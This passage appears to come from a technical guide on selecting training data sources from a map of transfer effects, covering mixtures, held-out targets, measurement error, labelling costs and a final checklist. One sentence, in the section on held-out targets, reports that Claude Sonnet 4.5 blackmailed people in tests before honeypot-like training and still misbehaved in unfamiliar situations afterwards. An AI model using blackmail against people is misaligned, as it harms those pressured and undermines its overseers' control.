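The remedy is to measure sources inside mixtures, as Siboni and Rostami did. Li, Nguyen and Zhang (2023) had earlier fitted a similar additive model in *Identification of Negative Transfers in Multitask Learning Using Surrogate Models*, but with the target's own data in every mixture. One experiment used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, with one US state as the target and 50 others as sources. The fitted model was much more accurate than averages of single-source effects at predicting whether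 a new mixture would help or harm. At most eight runs per source were enough, so the number of runs grew in proportion to the number of sources, while the number of possible mixtures grows exponentially.

The same difficulty affects the selection of individual examples. *SPICE* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a greedy method to pick the examples that carried the most information for the model. The information gained from each new example fell to half its starting value within 10 to 30 steps, and it fell fastest when the examples pulled the model's weights in conflicting directions. *SPICE* therefore subtracted a penalty for conflict from each example's score, though a very informative example could still be chosen. Two 7-billion-parameter models trained on 10% of the data, chosen this way, did at least as well across eight benchmarks as when trained on all of it. An overseer could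 similarly subtract a source's measured harm to other targets from its benefits when deciding whether to use it.

### The average and the worst-served target

The best pair in the example leaves the low-resource language with 0.4 of the gain its own labels would give. If the worst-served target matters most, easy chat and agent tasks are the better choice, because they raise the minimum to 0.5 and lower the total by only 0.1.

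Giving the neglected target more weight can leave another target neglected. If the weight on the low-resource language rises from 1 to 1.2, the best pair becomes hard English and the low-resource language, which leaves agent tasks at 0.3. Setting a minimum standard first is safer, as it is with languages. Adding a third source removes the conflict in this example, because hard English, the low-resource language and agent tasks together give both the highest total (3.9) and the highest minimum (0.9).

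The guarantee for greedy selection does not apply to maximizing the minimum, because an addition can help more when the set is already larger. For example, adding easy chat to hard English alone leaves the minimum at 0.3, but adding it to hard English and agent tasks raises the minimum from 0.4 to 0.5. Checking every possible set or using an exact optimizer is safer for this aim.

Suvarna, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *SUPERNOVA*, compared choosing sources by their average effect with choosing them separately for each target. They used reinforcement learning to train a small Qwen3 model on each of 83 source tasks, then measured the share of problems it solved in at least one of eight attempts, across 23 kinds of reasoning problem. The share was 21.5% with the best source and 13.9% with the worst, and several sources left the model worse than before training.

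The researchers then trained on mixtures chosen by two rules. The model scored 21.7% with the two sources that had the best averages, and 22.8% with the two best sources for each target combined into one larger mixture. When they took only the top source under each rule, choosing by average did better, at 21.5% against 18.3% for choosing by target. These differences are small, and the researchers used the same problems to choose the sources and to compare the mixtures. The experiment is better evidence against using many sources, since taking the top 4, 8 or 16 never beat taking the top two under either rule.

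### Targets kept out of the choice

A target can influence the choice of sources even if it is absent from the training data. If the overseer picks the mixture that does best on loan applications, the loan score will overstate how well the model handles other tasks it never trained on. The overseer should therefore keep at least one target out of both training and selection.

Suvarna and colleagues tested their final training set, drawn from 31 tasks, on four benchmarks they had not used to choose it. The small model's average score rose from 53.5% to 64.6%, compared with 61.2% when it was trained on the better of two other datasets. Nearly all of the gain came from BBH, the easier predecessor of the benchmark that guided the selection, where the score rose by 29.1 points, and from a set of logic puzzles, where it rose by 15.0 points. The score rose by only 0.9 points on academic questions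 and fell by 0.5 points on mathematics. Held-out targets should therefore differ in kind from the targets in the table, and the overseer should look at each score separately.

The same precaution applies to behavior, since after honeypot-like training Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in tests but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations. If a model fails on a held-out target and the overseer then trains on that target, it can no longer serve as an independent check, and the overseer needs a new one.

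### Errors and changes in the table

The best pair in the example leads by only 0.1, which measurement error could easily explain. Suppose each entry off the diagonal has a standard error of 0.05. The comparison between the best pair and easy chat with agent tasks depends on four such entries, so the difference has a standard error of

√4 × 0.05 = 0.1

which is as large as the difference itself. There is then roughly a one in six chance that easy chat and agent tasks are really the better pair.

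Choosing the highest total also favours sets whose errors happen to be positive. If all six pairs were equally good, and each total had an independent standard error of 0.1, the highest would exceed its true value by about 0.13 on average. To test how much the choice depends on such errors, the overseer can add random errors of the right size to the table, choose again, and repeat this a thousand times. If the choices are mostly split between two or three sets, the overseer should train on each of them with fresh seeds and compare the results. The optimizer in *Taskonomy* has no such step, and Zamir and colleagues list its failure to account for uncertainty as a limitation.

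A change of model or data can also make the table out of date, though studies disagree about how easily this happens. Siboni and Rostami's map carried over well to models of other sizes but poorly to another body of text. In *Taskonomy*, the optimizer's choices barely changed when the size of the networks varied by a factor of four and the amount of transfer data by a factor of 16. For joint training, however, Standley and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.08) between the effects of one task on another in a small network and those in a larger one. With only 5% of the data, most tasks got worse when trained with another. *Taskonomy*'s results may be more stable because its representations were frozen, which reduces competition between tasks, so the table will probably change more for an overseer who trains one model on everything.

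The choice of sources also depends on the budget and the list of candidates. *Beyond Single-Source Cognitive Taskonomy* (2026), another study of brain imaging, counted how often an optimizer chose to label each task across four budgets. It cautions that these counts apply only to the transfer costs, candidates and budgets it used. A source that an overseer rejected last year may be worth buying this year if the budget is larger.

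After a change of model, it is usually better to repeat a few runs than the whole map. In the example, a change of 0.1 in any one of five entries would bring another pair level with the best one. All five entries describe the effects of training on easy chat or hard English, so those are the runs to repeat first. A new subject area or training stage is a stronger reason to measure everything again.

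### When to label the target directly

With only one important target, a map is often unnecessary. If gains are roughly proportional to the number of labels, a source is a better buy than the target's own data only when

T(s,t) > (price of a source label) / (price of a target label)

with T measured as a share of the gain from the target's own data. At the average of 62% that Dymkiewicz and colleagues measured between languages, labels in another language are worth buying only if they cost less than 62% as much as direct ones.

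Making a map costs money, because the overseer has to label a batch from every candidate source before measuring anything. Suppose a bank has ten kinds of task and each label costs £8. A trial batch of 100 labels for each kind costs £8,000 in total. The same money would buy 1,000 labels for a single kind, so a bank that cares about only one kind should buy those instead. Labelling all ten fully, with 1,000 labels each, would cost £80,000. The trial batches, plus 900 more labels for each of the three best sources, would cost £29,600. The map is worth making if those three sources give most of the gain on the other seven kinds. Both plans need test sets, so the bank can leave their cost out of the comparison. However, trial batches of 100 may be too small to show an effect, and larger ones would reduce the saving.

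Some targets should have their own labels whatever the map shows, including rules that would be serious to break and targets that other training tends to damage. In the experiments by Dymkiewicz and colleagues, training on TruthfulQA helped the other benchmarks most, but TruthfulQA was also the most vulnerable to harm from training on them. Leaving it out of the mixture would therefore remove a good source of transfer and any protection its own labels could give against that harm.

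Transfer sometimes works better than direct labels. When Zamir and colleagues gave their optimizer enough budget to label all 26 tasks, it still chose transfers for some of them, because those transfers had done better than networks trained on the tasks' own labels.

### A checklist

1. List the targets, give each a weight, and set a minimum standard wherever failure would be serious.
2. Write a test set for every target that people can judge. Set aside at least one different kind of task that will play no part in training or selection.
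3. List the sources that people can label. Record the price of each, and have two people label the same sample to estimate how often the labels are wrong.
4. Decide which targets to label directly. If only one target matters, or direct labels are cheap for all of them, skip the map and go to step 9.
5. Prepare the sources before measuring them. State facts and rules in both orders, include a range of difficulty, vary the standing instructions and tools, and add easy cases in which the popular or polite answer is wrong.
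6. Score the untrained model on every target. Then train a fresh copy on each source, with the same budget and several seeds, and fill in the map in both directions.
7. Find the set of sources with the highest total among those that meet every minimum standard. Repeat the choice with random errors added to the map, and keep the two or three sets that win most often.
8. Train on each of those sets as a shuffled mixture, and again without the source most likely to interfere. Compare the results on fresh seeds.
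9. Test the chosen model on the task set aside in step 2. If it does badly, add a source that addresses the failure and set aside a new task for the next test.
10. After a change of model, data or earlier training, repeat the runs that decided the choice. Make a new map if their results have changed or the subject is new.
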